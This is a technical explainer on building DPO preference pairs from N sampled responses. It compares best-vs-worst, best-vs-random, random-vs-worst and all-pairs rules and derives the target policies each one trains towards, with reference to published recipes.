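# Best-of-N and worst-of-N response pairing for preference optimisation: what each choice trains the model to do

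## How preference pairs are built from N sampled responses

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of complete responses to the same prompt, with one response in each pair treated as better than the other. The model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over possible responses to each prompt, and training shifts that distribution. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score meant to reflect its quality, and then use reinforcement learning to train the policy towards high scores. DPO skips the reinforcement learning and fits the policy to the pairs with a logistic loss, a standard loss for yes-or-no outcomes.

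In the pipeline that Rafailov and colleagues described, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt and a person picks the better one. A common later method replaces the person with a reward model or a second language model acting as judge. Developers sample N responses to each prompt, score them, and keep only the highest-scored as the chosen response and the lowest-scored as the rejected response. They could also pair the best response with a random one, pair a random one with the worst, or use every possible pair, and these choices do not all train the same policy.

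### The loss and its gradient

In RLHF the aim is a policy that earns a high average reward $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and response $y$, without drifting far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the starting model. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty is a positive number $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty has a known form:

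$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities sum to one. If response A has a reward one point higher than response B, this policy multiplies the reference model's odds of A over B by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 at $\beta=0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

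$Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write, so it is expensive to estimate. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the formula for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho(x,y)+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Here $\rho(x,y)$ is the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. The first term on the right is the implicit reward, written $\hat r_\theta(x,y)$ for a policy $\pi_\theta$ with parameters $\theta$. It is positive when training has made the response more probable than under the reference model, and negative when less probable.

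To get from rewards to pairs, DPO relies on the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. The assumption is that the chance of one response beating another is a logistic function of their reward difference:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the difference enters, and both responses answer the same prompt, so the awkward term $\beta\log Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a probability that depends on the policy and the reference model alone. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over a dataset $\mathcal D$ of prompts with a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$:

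$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Its gradient, the quantity that determines each update of the parameters, is for a single pair

$$-\beta\;\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

The term in square brackets gives the direction of the update, which raises the log-probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. The $\sigma$ factor in front is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair incorrectly by a wide margin, and close to 0 when they rank it correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues reported that removing this weight could make the language model degenerate.

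At the first step of training, the policy is identical to the reference model, so the log probability ratio, and therefore the implicit reward, is 0 for every response. The two implicit rewards in each pair are equal, which gives every pair a loss of $-\log\sigma(0)=\log 2\approx 0.69$ and a gradient weight of $\sigma(0)=\tfrac12$. These values are the same whether the reward model scored the two responses 9 and 2 or 6 and 5.5, because the loss doesn't use the scores. The scores only determine which responses enter a pair and which of them counts as chosen.

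The weights become unequal as the policy changes. If the chosen response has become twice as probable as at the start and the rejected one half as probable, the pair's weight has fallen to one third at $\beta=0.5$, but only to 0.47 at $\beta=0.1$. The weight never depends on the reward gap, which is the difference between the two reward-model scores. Lambert lists this among DPO's weaknesses in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, saying that the method gives every pair equal weight although preference data can carry a richer label than better or worse. Strictly speaking, the weights are equal only at the start.

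Picking pairs by score also fits poorly with the Bradley–Terry assumption. Under that model, the weaker response should win some comparisons, and how often it wins indicates the size of the reward difference. If the higher-scored response is always labelled as chosen, the lower-scored one never wins, so the loss keeps falling as the implicit-reward difference grows and has no minimum at any finite difference. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) notes that practitioners often cannot check the assumption, and derives the loss-minimising policy without it. That result depends on the distributions of the chosen and rejected responses, which the pairing rule changes.

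### The pairing rules on one example

Suppose a model writes five responses to a prompt, and a reward model scores them on a scale of 1 to 10. Response A gets 9, B gets 8, C gets 6, D gets 5 and E gets 2.

| Rule | Chosen | Rejected | Pairs | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-worst | A | E | 1 | 7 |
| Best-vs-random | A | B, C, D or E, at random | 1 | 1, 3, 4 or 7 (mean 3.75) |
| Random-vs-worst | A, B, C or D, at random | E | 1 | 7, 6, 4 or 3 (mean 5) |
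| All-pairs | the higher-scored of each two | the lower-scored of each two | 10 | 1 to 7 (mean 3.4) |
| Fine-tuning on the best alone | A | none | none | none |

All-pairs often includes a minimum reward gap. With a minimum of 3, the pairs A–B, B–C and C–D drop out and seven remain. Unlike the other rules, all-pairs can use the same response as both chosen and rejected. Without the minimum, C is chosen in two pairs and rejected in two others. Fine-tuning on the best response alone is ordinary supervised training. It raises the log-probability of A and uses neither a rejected response nor a reference model. Pan and colleagues use "best-vs" names when describing a comparison by Khaki and colleagues (2024) of ways to build pairs from k generated answers. "Random-vs-worst" and "all-pairs" are plain descriptions.

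"Best-of-N" is a way to pick the chosen response and "worst-of-N" is a way to pick the rejected one, and a developer can use either without the other. Best-vs-random pairs the best response with a random one as the rejected response, and random-vs-worst pairs a random chosen response with the worst one. An experimenter who moves from two random responses to best-vs-worst changes both choices at once, and so can't tell from a better model which change produced the gain. The four pairing rules begin to differ at N = 3, because two responses can form only one pair, with the better one chosen and the worse one rejected.

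Best-of-N can also mean sampling N responses to a user's question and returning the one with the highest score, which involves no training. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used the term this way when they tested their reward model in *UltraFeedback*. From here on, best-of-N refers to the choice of training data.

### From rankings to best-vs-worst

Collecting several responses per prompt predates DPO. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) trained a reward model on labellers' choices of the best of four samples. These comparisons were hard, and even the paper's authors agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

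OpenAI's InstructGPT project moved from picking a single response to ranking them all. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), labellers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, and the team used all-pairs to train its reward model, which gave 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. With K responses, each one appears in K − 1 pairs, so comparisons from one prompt overlap heavily. When the team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted within a single pass. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in one batch element and averaging their losses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that without averaging, prompts with more responses would contribute more to the total loss because they generate more pairs. The same is true of all-pairs in DPO.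 At N = 5, a prompt contributes ten pairs under all-pairs but one under best-vs-worst, so anyone comparing the two fairly has to state how they weight prompts.

UltraFeedback, released in October 2023, gave open developers a large set of scored responses to build pairs from. Cui and colleagues collected 63,967 prompts and four responses to each, and had GPT-4 score every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. They showed GPT-4 all four responses to a prompt together to keep the scores consistent. The dataset's listed size is 340,025 pairs. Using every possible pair would give six per prompt, or 383,802 in total, so the listed size is close to an all-pairs count, and ties may explain the shortfall.

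Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used these scores to build DPO pairs for a 7-billion-parameter chat model. They took the response with the highest mean score as chosen and a random one of the other three as rejected, which is best-vs-random with N = 4. They picked the rejected response at random, rather than taking the lowest-scored one, to "encourage diversity and make the DPO objective more challenging". In the five-response example, a random partner for A is sometimes B, which scores only one point lower, and the pair A–B requires a finer distinction than A–E. For comparison, they also fine-tuned a model on the top-ranked responses alone.

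UltraFeedback's four responses to each prompt come from different models, whereas the recipe draws N samples from one model. Cui and colleagues picked the four models at random for each prompt from a pool of 17, which ranged from GPT-4 and Bard to Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B. They also put a different guiding principle in the system prompt to vary the behaviour further. The best response to a prompt may therefore be GPT-4's and the worst Pythia's, and the two can differ in style and knowledge as well as in quality. The team anticipated part of this problem and included models of several sizes from the same family, so that one style of writing would appear at different quality levels.

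When all N responses are sampled from one model, they come from the same distribution, so a response's rank estimates its quantile, the share of that model's responses to the prompt that score below it. If that model is also the policy's starting point, the best of five is something the policy already writes from time to time. In a set that mixes responses from several models, the best of four may be something the policy would almost never write, and the worst may be far below anything it produces. A developer who samples responses can also choose N, which is already fixed in an existing annotated set.

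In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used both existing preference pairs and pairs built from a model's own responses. SimPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, but they also trained ordinary DPO models on the same pairs. For base models they had fine-tuned themselves, they used the UltraFeedback pairs unchanged. For off-the-shelf instruction-tuned models, they kept only the UltraFeedback prompts and had each model write five new responses at a sampling temperature of 0.8. PairRM, a small ranking model, scored the five, and the highest and lowest became the pair. This was meant to reduce the mismatch between the training data and the model being trained. They describe the setup as closer to on-policy, a term for data sampled from the model being trained or from its starting checkpoint. They generated the data in one pass, so after the first updates the responses came from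 a slightly outdated version of the policy. Best-vs-worst pairs have also been used to train reward models, as in West-of-N.

### Current recipes

Developers were using this recipe in October 2026 for LLM-jp-4, a family of open Japanese language models (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-jp-4*). After the initial training, they applied supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, with no reinforcement learning. They sampled four responses to each prompt from the fine-tuned model at temperature 1.0. The judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, gave each response a whole-number helpfulness score from 1 to 10. The highest-scored response became the chosen one and the lowest-scored the rejected one. For a set of safety prompts, the judge used a separate scale from 1 to 5.

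Whole-number scores produce ties. When several responses tied for the top score, Liu and colleagues picked one at random as the chosen response, and when several tied for the bottom score they kept up to two as rejected, so one prompt could yield two pairs. They then kept a helpfulness pair only if its best response scored above 6 and its reward gap was at least 2, and they also limited length differences. Four responses scored 9, 9, 8 and 8 give no pair because the gap is too small. Scores of 6, 5, 3 and 2 give none because the best response is too weak to serve as a model answer. After filtering, 154,561 pairs remained for the 8-billion-parameter model and 144,131 for the larger one, each set built from that model's own responses. Training used $\beta=0.5$ and started from the fine-tuned model, which was also the reference model. A pair scored 10 and 1 and a pair scored 8 and 6 therefore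 both had a weight of one half in the first update, and the size of the reward gap could affect training only through the thresholds.

In *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed nearly the same steps for a narrower task, training models to rewrite self-critical explanations of bad events more constructively. A judge model rated each candidate from 1 to 5 on four criteria, and the team paired the candidates with the highest and lowest averages if those averages differed by at least 0.5. They also removed pairs in which the two texts were near-duplicates.

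Zhou and colleagues then trained on the chosen responses alone, with the same configuration, to see whether the rejected ones were needed. This fine-tuning slightly improved scores on three of the criteria and lowered the coherence score by 0.19. DPO on the pairs raised coherence by 0.08, and its gains on the other three criteria were three to five times those from fine-tuning. The comparison covers one specialised task and small models. It also changes the loss and the reference model along with the data, so it supports DPO over plain fine-tuning in that setting but doesn't show what the lowest-scored response contributed or whether a random one would have worked as well.

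## The policy each pairing rule aims at

The outcome of a training run depends on the pairing rule, the model, the number of pairs and when training stops. To isolate the rule's effect, we define its target as the policy that would minimise the DPO loss given unlimited pairs and a model that can represent any distribution over responses. In practice, the two responses in a pair are not independent, so the target differs from the one predicted by the simplest theory, which assumes they are.

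### Independent chosen and rejected responses

Pan and colleagues derived the target for pairs whose members are independent draws, the chosen response from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected response from a distribution $\pi_l$:

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all responses turns it into probabilities.

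Their proof differentiates the loss with respect to the whole distribution, but simple counting leads to the same formula. Take two responses, $y$ and $y'$. In a large dataset, pairs with $y$ chosen and $y'$ rejected occur in proportion to $\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')$. Pairs with the opposite labels occur in proportion to $\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)$. Response $y$ therefore wins this share of its comparisons with $y'$:

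$$\frac{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')}{\pi_w(y)\,\pi_l(y')+\pi_w(y')\,\pi_l(y)}=\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}-\log\frac{\pi_w(y')}{\pi_l(y')}\right)$$

A logistic loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the observed share. Each response's implicit reward must then equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, up to a constant shared by all responses to the prompt. Dividing by $\beta$ and exponentiating gives the formula.

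Pan and colleagues also show that this policy solves the RLHF problem with $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ as the reward. A response that is twice as common among chosen responses as among rejected ones has a reward of $\log 2\approx 0.69$, regardless of its score from the reward model.

### Best against an independent random response

The theorem covers any two distributions. The derivations below apply it to best-of-N and worst-of-N sampling, which Pan and colleagues did not do. They assume that the reference model wrote the N samples, that no two responses tie, and that each individual response has a low probability. The quantile $u$ of a random sample is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

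The best of N samples falls below quantile $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$. Differentiating gives its density, $N u^{N-1}$. Similarly, the worst of N samples has density $N(1-u)^{N-1}$. Both densities are relative to the reference model, whose density is 1 everywhere. A response at the 90th percentile is 3.3 times as common among best-of-5 responses as among ordinary samples, and one at the median is 0.31 times as common.

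Suppose the rejected response is a fresh random sample from the reference model. The ratio $\pi_w/\pi_l$ is then $Nu^{N-1}$, and the target multiplies the reference model's density by a constant times $u^{(N-1)/\beta}$. This has the same form as a best-of-M density, $Mu^{M-1}$, with

$$M=1+\frac{N-1}{\beta}$$

DPO on these pairs therefore targets a best-of-M policy, where M equals N only when $\beta=1$. The table gives the target for N = 5. The win rate, $M/(M+1)$, is the chance that a response from the target policy outscores one from the reference model. The last column gives the target's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model.

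| $\beta$ | M | Win rate | Median quantile | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 83.3% | 0.871 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 | 41 | 97.6% | 0.983 | 2.74 |
| 0.01 | 401 | 99.8% | 0.998 | 5.00 |

Pan and colleagues note that developers often set $\beta$ between 0.03 and 0.1. For N = 5, that range gives targets between best-of-134 and best-of-41. These targets are hard to reconcile with their argument that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO, and that it would be unreasonable to expect a trained model to write much better ones. In their formula, this limit appears at $\beta=1$, where drawing the rejected response from the reference model makes the target equal to $\pi_w$. At $\beta=0.1$, half of the target's responses lie above the 98th percentile, compared with only about 8% of the best-of-5 training responses. Any ceiling at that setting has to come from finite data and limited training.

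The divergence column uses the formula $\log M-(M-1)/M$. For a best-of-N policy, it follows from averaging $\log(Nu^{N-1})$ over the policy's own responses, because the average of $\log u$ for the best of N samples is $-1/N$. According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), earlier papers treated $\log N-(N-1)/N$ as the exact divergence, and later work proved that it is an upper bound. The bound is close when each possible response has a low probability, as is usually the case for long answers. For a prompt with only two possible responses, both equally likely, best-of-5 sampling has a divergence of 0.55, and the bound is 0.81.

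A best-of-M policy is a sensible target by at least one standard, which is win rate at a given divergence from the reference model. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) derives the policy that maximises this win rate. The optimal policy's density is proportional to the reference density times $e^{cu}$, where a larger $c$ allows more divergence. At the same divergence, best-of-n comes within one percentage point of the optimal win rate at n = 2 and closer still at larger n. So in the independent version of best-vs-random, changing $\beta$ moves the target along a nearly optimal curve of win rate against divergence.

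The standard matters, however, because a win rate ignores how much better the winning response is. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* measures mean reward instead and gives an example with three possible responses. Their probabilities are 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. For n = 5, the mean reward of best-of-n works out to 0.28, whereas the best policy at the same divergence reaches 0.37. That policy puts more probability on the response with the much higher reward, which best-of-n can't do because it uses only the ranking.

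### The worst response on the rejected side

Replace the random rejected response with the worst of a separate batch of N samples. The ratio becomes $(u/(1-u))^{N-1}$, and the target multiplies the reference density by a constant times

$$\left(\frac{u}{1-u}\right)^{(N-1)/\beta}$$

This curve grows without limit as $u$ approaches 1. If the exponent $(N-1)/\beta$ is below 1, the area under the curve is finite and a proper target exists. With N = 5 and $\beta=8$, for example, the exponent is 0.5 and the target's win rate is 75%. If the exponent is 1 or more, the area is infinite and the curve cannot be normalised into a probability distribution. For N = 5 this happens at every $\beta$ up to 4, which includes all the usual settings.

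A real model has a finite number of responses of bounded length, so a target exists, but nearly all its probability lies on the top response. Consider a prompt with 100 equally likely responses and N = 5. The top response is the best of five samples 4.9% of the time. It is the worst of five only if all five samples are that same response, which has a probability of one in ten billion. The ratio of the first probability to the second is about 490 million, 32 times the ratio for the second-best response. At $\beta=1$, the target gives the top response 96% of the probability. If the rejected response were instead an independent random sample, the top response would get 4.9% at $\beta=1$ and about 34% at $\beta=0.1$.

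Random-vs-worst pairing uses an ordinary sample as the chosen response. Its independent version has the ratio $1/\big(N(1-u)^{N-1}\big)$, and the target multiplies the reference density by a constant times $(1-u)^{-(N-1)/\beta}$. This also has infinite area once $(N-1)/\beta$ reaches 1. In the 100-response example at $\beta=1$, the top response again gets 96% of the probability, so choosing a random response instead of the best one hardly changes the target. This is because the target depends on how often a response is chosen relative to how often it is rejected, and a top response is almost never rejected, even though it is chosen only at the ordinary rate.

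This table gives $\pi_w/\pi_l$ for N = 5 at four quantiles. At $\beta=1$, the target is the reference density multiplied by these ratios and then rescaled.

| Independent version of | $u=0.1$ | $u=0.5$ | $u=0.9$ | $u=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-random | 0.0005 | 0.31 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Random-vs-worst | 0.30 | 3.2 | 2,000 | 20 million |
| Best-vs-worst | 0.00015 | 1 | 6,561 | 96 million |

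Each best-vs-worst entry is the product of the two above it. Best-vs-random pairing mainly separates poor responses from average ones. It changes the ratio by a factor of 625 between the 10th percentile and the median, but by only 1.5 between the 90th and 99th percentiles. Random-vs-worst pairing mainly separates good responses from excellent ones, changing the ratio by a factor of about 10 over the first range and 10,000 over the second.

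This last effect needs more data than anyone has, because it depends on how rarely excellent responses are the worst of their batch. In 150,000 pairs with N = 5, the worst response would come from the top tenth about once or twice. A dataset of that size can show that the top tenth is better than the rest, but it contains almost no information about how responses within the top tenth rank against each other.

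The table is also relevant to Pan and colleagues' argument that the rejected distribution may matter little. If two rejected distributions differ only where chosen responses are rare, the ratio stays much the same where chosen responses are common, and so does the target. As support, they cite Khaki and colleagues' finding that best-vs-worst and best-vs-random perform similarly. But random and worst-of-N responses differ most among the highest-ranked responses, where best-of-N responses are common, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Taken literally, the theorem gives the two rules very different targets, so the similar results need another explanation.

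All-pairs has a simpler form because two responses picked at random from N samples are equivalent to two random samples. The chosen response therefore has the density of a best-of-2, $2u$, and the rejected one has that of a worst-of-2, $2(1-u)$. For any N, the independent version multiplies the reference density by a constant times $(u/(1-u))^{1/\beta}$. The area under this factor is infinite when $\beta \le 1$, compared with $\beta \le N-1$ for best-vs-worst.

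### Pairs from the same N samples

In the recipes that developers use, the chosen and rejected responses come from the same batch, which changes how often each response is rejected. Tunstall and colleagues picked the rejected response from those left after removing the best, so a top response was less likely to be rejected than in a fresh random draw. With N = 5, a response at the 99th percentile is about 98 times as common among the chosen as among the rejected under this rule, compared with 4.8 times when the rejected response is a fresh random draw.

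The larger effect of drawing both responses from a single batch is that the chosen one is always better. When the responses are drawn independently, the chosen one is sometimes worse. A fresh random sample beats the best of five in one pair out of six, and the worst of a second batch of five beats the best of the first in one pair out of 252. These reversals keep the implicit-reward difference that minimises the loss finite. Single-batch pairs have no reversals, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.31 at a difference of 1 to 0.000045 at 10.

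In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that training on best-vs-random pairs and training on best-vs-worst pairs minimise the same margin-maximising loss, where the margin is the reward difference between the better and the worse response. The two rules differ only in how often each pair of responses appears. If the rewards can take any value, neither rule's loss has a finite minimum. They study reward models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, but DPO uses the same loss with the implicit reward in place of the reward model's output.

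With a finite set of responses, DPO moves the policy towards putting all its probability on the highest-scored response. The end point is the same for best-vs-random, best-vs-worst and all-pairs, provided that every two responses are sometimes paired. $\beta$ does not change the end point, but it affects how far the policy must move to reach a given loss. At $\beta=0.1$, an implicit-reward difference of 3 requires the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one to grow by a factor of $e^{30}$, or about ten trillion. Real training stops well before the policy reaches the end point, so the pairing rule matters because it affects which differences the policy learns first and how far it moves towards the end point.

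Pukdee and colleagues then ask whether the practical rules still resemble the independent versions, which they first solve exactly for a finite set of responses. Let $F$ be the chance that a random sample scores no higher than response $y$, and $F^-$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. The probability that $y$ is the best of N is $F^N-(F^-)^N$. When the best response is paired with an independent random response, the learned reward is the log of the ratio between this probability and the probability of drawing $y$ in a single sample. When it is paired with an independent worst response, the denominator is the probability that $y$ is the worst of N.

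Both learned rewards put all responses in the correct order. For best-vs-random, the proof rewrites the ratio of the two probabilities as a sum:

$$\frac{F^N-(F^-)^N}{F-F^-}=\sum_{j=0}^{N-1}F^{\,N-1-j}(F^-)^{\,j}$$

A better response has a higher $F$ and $F^-$, so its sum is larger. For best-vs-worst, factoring the divisor in the same way gives a sum that is smaller for a better response, which again preserves the order.

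The learned reward ranks every response in the same order as the original reward model, but it doesn't preserve the sizes of the differences between scores. With N = 5 and rare responses, the learned reward differs by 6.4 between the 10th percentile and the median but by only 0.38 between the 90th and 99th percentiles, whatever scores the original reward model gave. DPO on these pairs therefore doesn't target the RLHF policy for the original scores.

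The practical rules approach these solutions as N grows. Pukdee and colleagues measure the gap as the average squared difference between margins over the training pairs. The gap is at most a constant divided by N − 1 for best-vs-random, and at most a constant times $\rho^N$, for some $\rho$ below 1, for best-vs-worst. These bounds assume that rewards stay between $-B$ and $B$, which rules out infinite margins, and that averaging any two allowed reward functions gives another allowed one. Neural networks don't generally satisfy the second condition.

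For language models, the bounds are not very informative at the values of N in common use. The proof sets $1-\rho$ to the probability of the single best or single worst response to a prompt, whichever is smaller. If that probability is one in a million, $\rho^5$ is 0.999995, and the exponential rate has no practical effect until N reaches the millions. The best-vs-random bound is loose for a different reason. At $B=5$, the proof multiplies the distance between the two pair distributions by more than a million, although the squared difference can't exceed 400. The margins in the exact solutions also grow in proportion to N and eventually exceed any fixed $B$, after which the theorem can only compare the best-fitting rewards within that limit. The results show which rewards the practical rules approach in principle, but do not establish that five samples come close.

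### A squared loss with a finite margin

Gui and colleagues wanted to train a model to imitate best-of-n sampling, so that users would get its quality without the cost of generating n responses to each question. They considered fine-tuning on the best responses alone, which has the best-of-n policy as its exact target. In their experiments this improved only slightly on the reference model, and they judged it an inefficient use of data. They therefore also used the worst response, but replaced DPO's logistic loss with a squared one:

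$$\mathcal L_{\text{IPO-BoN}}=\mathbb E\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_{\text{worst}}\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{best}}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\text{worst}}\mid x)}-m_n\right)^2\right]$$

The name comes from IPO, an alternative to DPO that uses a squared loss. The first two terms measure how much training has raised the log odds of the best response over the worst, and $m_n$ is the desired increase. The loss rises if the increase is either too small or too large, so widening the margin past $m_n$ no longer lowers the loss.

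Gui and colleagues set $m_n$ to the average increase under the best-of-n policy. That policy multiplies the reference density by $nu^{n-1}$, so for a given pair it raises the log odds by

$$(n-1)\big(\log u_{\text{best}}-\log u_{\text{worst}}\big)$$

To find the average, note that $-\log u$ for a random response follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, like the waiting time for an alarm that rings at random. The best response corresponds to the first of n alarms, with an average wait of $1/n$. The worst corresponds to the last, with an average wait of $1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1n$. Subtracting leaves

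$$m_n=(n-1)\left(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1{n-1}\right)$$

For n = 5, the margin is $4\times 2.083=8.33$, which multiplies the odds by about 4,200. In the paper's notation, the margin is $1/(2\beta_n^*)$, so $\beta_5^*=0.06$. For n = 8, the margin is 18.15 and $\beta_8^*$ is 0.02755, which matches the value listed in the paper's experimental details.

The match with best-of-n holds only on average. Under the best-of-n policy, a pair at quantiles 0.9 and 0.1 has a larger margin than one at 0.6 and 0.4, but the squared loss sets the same target, $m_n$, for both. Gui and colleagues state that the best-of-n policy minimises this loss, but a match on average doesn't guarantee that. For n = 2, the exact minimiser multiplies the reference density by a constant times $e^{2u}$, whereas best-of-2 multiplies it by $2u$. The minimiser has a loss of one third, while best-of-2 has a loss of 1, the same as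 the untrained reference model. Their win rates are close, at 65.7% for the minimiser and 66.7% for best-of-2. For n = 8, best-of-8 has a loss of about 74, while a policy of the form $e^{cu}$ can reach about 9. The squared loss gives training a finite end point, but that end point isn't exactly best-of-n.

A second weakness is that the loss depends only on the odds between the two responses. A model can reach the desired margin by making both less probable, as long as the worst response's probability falls further. The lost probability goes to other responses, and Gui and colleagues found that it tended to go to very long ones. They therefore added the fine-tuning loss on the best response, which keeps its probability high. The combined method, BoNBoN, gives the fine-tuning loss a weight of 0.005 and the squared loss a weight of 0.995. They chose these weights so that the two terms, which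 have different scales, would contribute about equally.

Gui and colleagues tested the method on Pythia-2.8b, a small open language model, with 106,754 single-turn dialogues and 92,831 posts to summarise. They used an existing reward model as the ground truth to rank the samples, relabel the original human preference pairs and judge the final win rates. The tests therefore measure how well each method raises a known score and don't account for errors in that score. For comparison, they also trained DPO and IPO models on the original pairs and on the best and worst of eight samples, with several values of $\beta$ for each.

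At a given divergence from the reference model or a given average response length, BoNBoN reached higher win rates than all these alternatives. DPO and IPO could match its win rate only with much larger side effects, in some cases nearly doubling the average length. The estimated divergence often didn't reflect this change in length, so a developer tracking only divergence could have missed it. Training on best-of-8 responses also worked much better than training on the original pairs. Making $\beta_8^*$ five times larger or smaller clearly lowered win rates or lengthened responses, which suggests that the derived margin is a good setting even though best-of-n isn't the exact minimiser.

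The DPO runs on best-vs-worst pairs used $\beta$ from 0.05 to 5. With N = 8, the independent version of best-vs-worst has a proper target only when $\beta$ is above 7, so none of these runs had one even under the independence assumption.

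## Which comparisons each rule keeps: two responses or all N

In practice, training stops before the loss is fully minimised, so the trained policy depends on which comparisons the pairing rule keeps and which updates they produce.

### The first update on five responses

In the first update, every pair has a gradient weight of one half. We can therefore see how a rule treats a response by subtracting the number of pairs in which it is rejected from the number in which it is chosen, then dividing by the total number of pairs. The table shows the results for responses A to E from the earlier example, which scored 9, 8, 6, 5 and 2.

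| Rule | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-vs-worst | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Best-vs-random | +1 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Random-vs-worst | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −1 |
| All-pairs | +0.4 | +0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| All-pairs, minimum gap 3 | +0.43 | +0.29 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.57 |

A positive weight pushes the response's log-probability up and a negative weight pushes it down. The best-vs-random and random-vs-worst rows average over the possible partners, since any single pair has one +1 and one −1.

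Best-vs-worst pushes A up and E down, and does not use B, C or D. Best-vs-random pushes A up and everything else down, and on average it pushes B (score 8) down as hard as E (score 2). Random-vs-worst pushes E down and everything else up, including the mediocre D. All-pairs sets the push by rank, giving the response ranked $i$ from the top of $N$ a weight of $2(N+1-2i)/(N(N-1))$. Requiring a minimum reward gap shifts these weights towards outliers. E scores far below the rest and keeps all four of its pairs, so its weight grows, while D loses its pair with C and its weight shrinks.

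These weights multiply the gradients of log-probabilities, but the change in a response's probability also depends on what the responses have in common. The model computes all five probabilities with the same parameters, so an update that raises the probability of A also tends to raise that of similar texts. If A and B open with the same paragraph, its terms are the same in both log-probabilities and cancel in the pair A–B, so the update acts only on the text after the two answers diverge. A and E may differ from the first word, in which case no terms cancel in the pair A–E.

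The two rules also differ in later updates. Under all-pairs, C starts with a weight of zero because it wins two comparisons and loses two. Suppose training on other prompts raises C's implicit reward to 1 while the other four stay at 0. The two pairs that C should lose now have a gradient weight of 0.73 each, and the two it should win have 0.27 each. C's net weight becomes −0.18 on the scale of the table, about as strong as D's initial weight. Under best-vs-worst, C is in no pair, so nothing in the data for this prompt corrects the drift.

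### Which quantiles meet

To describe the comparisons over many prompts, let $u$ and $v$ be the quantiles of the lower and higher responses in a pair. As before, assume that no responses tie and that each has a low probability. The quantiles of two random responses are then independent and uniform, so sorting them gives a density of 2 over all pairs with $u<v$.

The best of N samples has density $Nv^{N-1}$ at $v$. The other samples are spread evenly between 0 and $v$, so a random one of them has density $1/v$, and the joint density for best-vs-random is $Nv^{N-2}$. For best-vs-worst, there are $N(N-1)$ ways to pick the best and worst samples, and the remaining $N-2$ must all fall between $u$ and $v$, so the joint density is $N(N-1)(v-u)^{N-2}$. By symmetry with best-vs-random, the joint density for random-vs-worst is $N(1-u)^{N-2}$.

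The table gives these densities and, for N = 5, the share of pairs on each side of the median.

| Rule | Density | Both above median | Both below | One on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-pairs | $2$ | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Best-vs-random | $Nv^{N-2}$ | 38% | 3% | 59% |
| Random-vs-worst | $N(1-u)^{N-2}$ | 3% | 38% | 59% |
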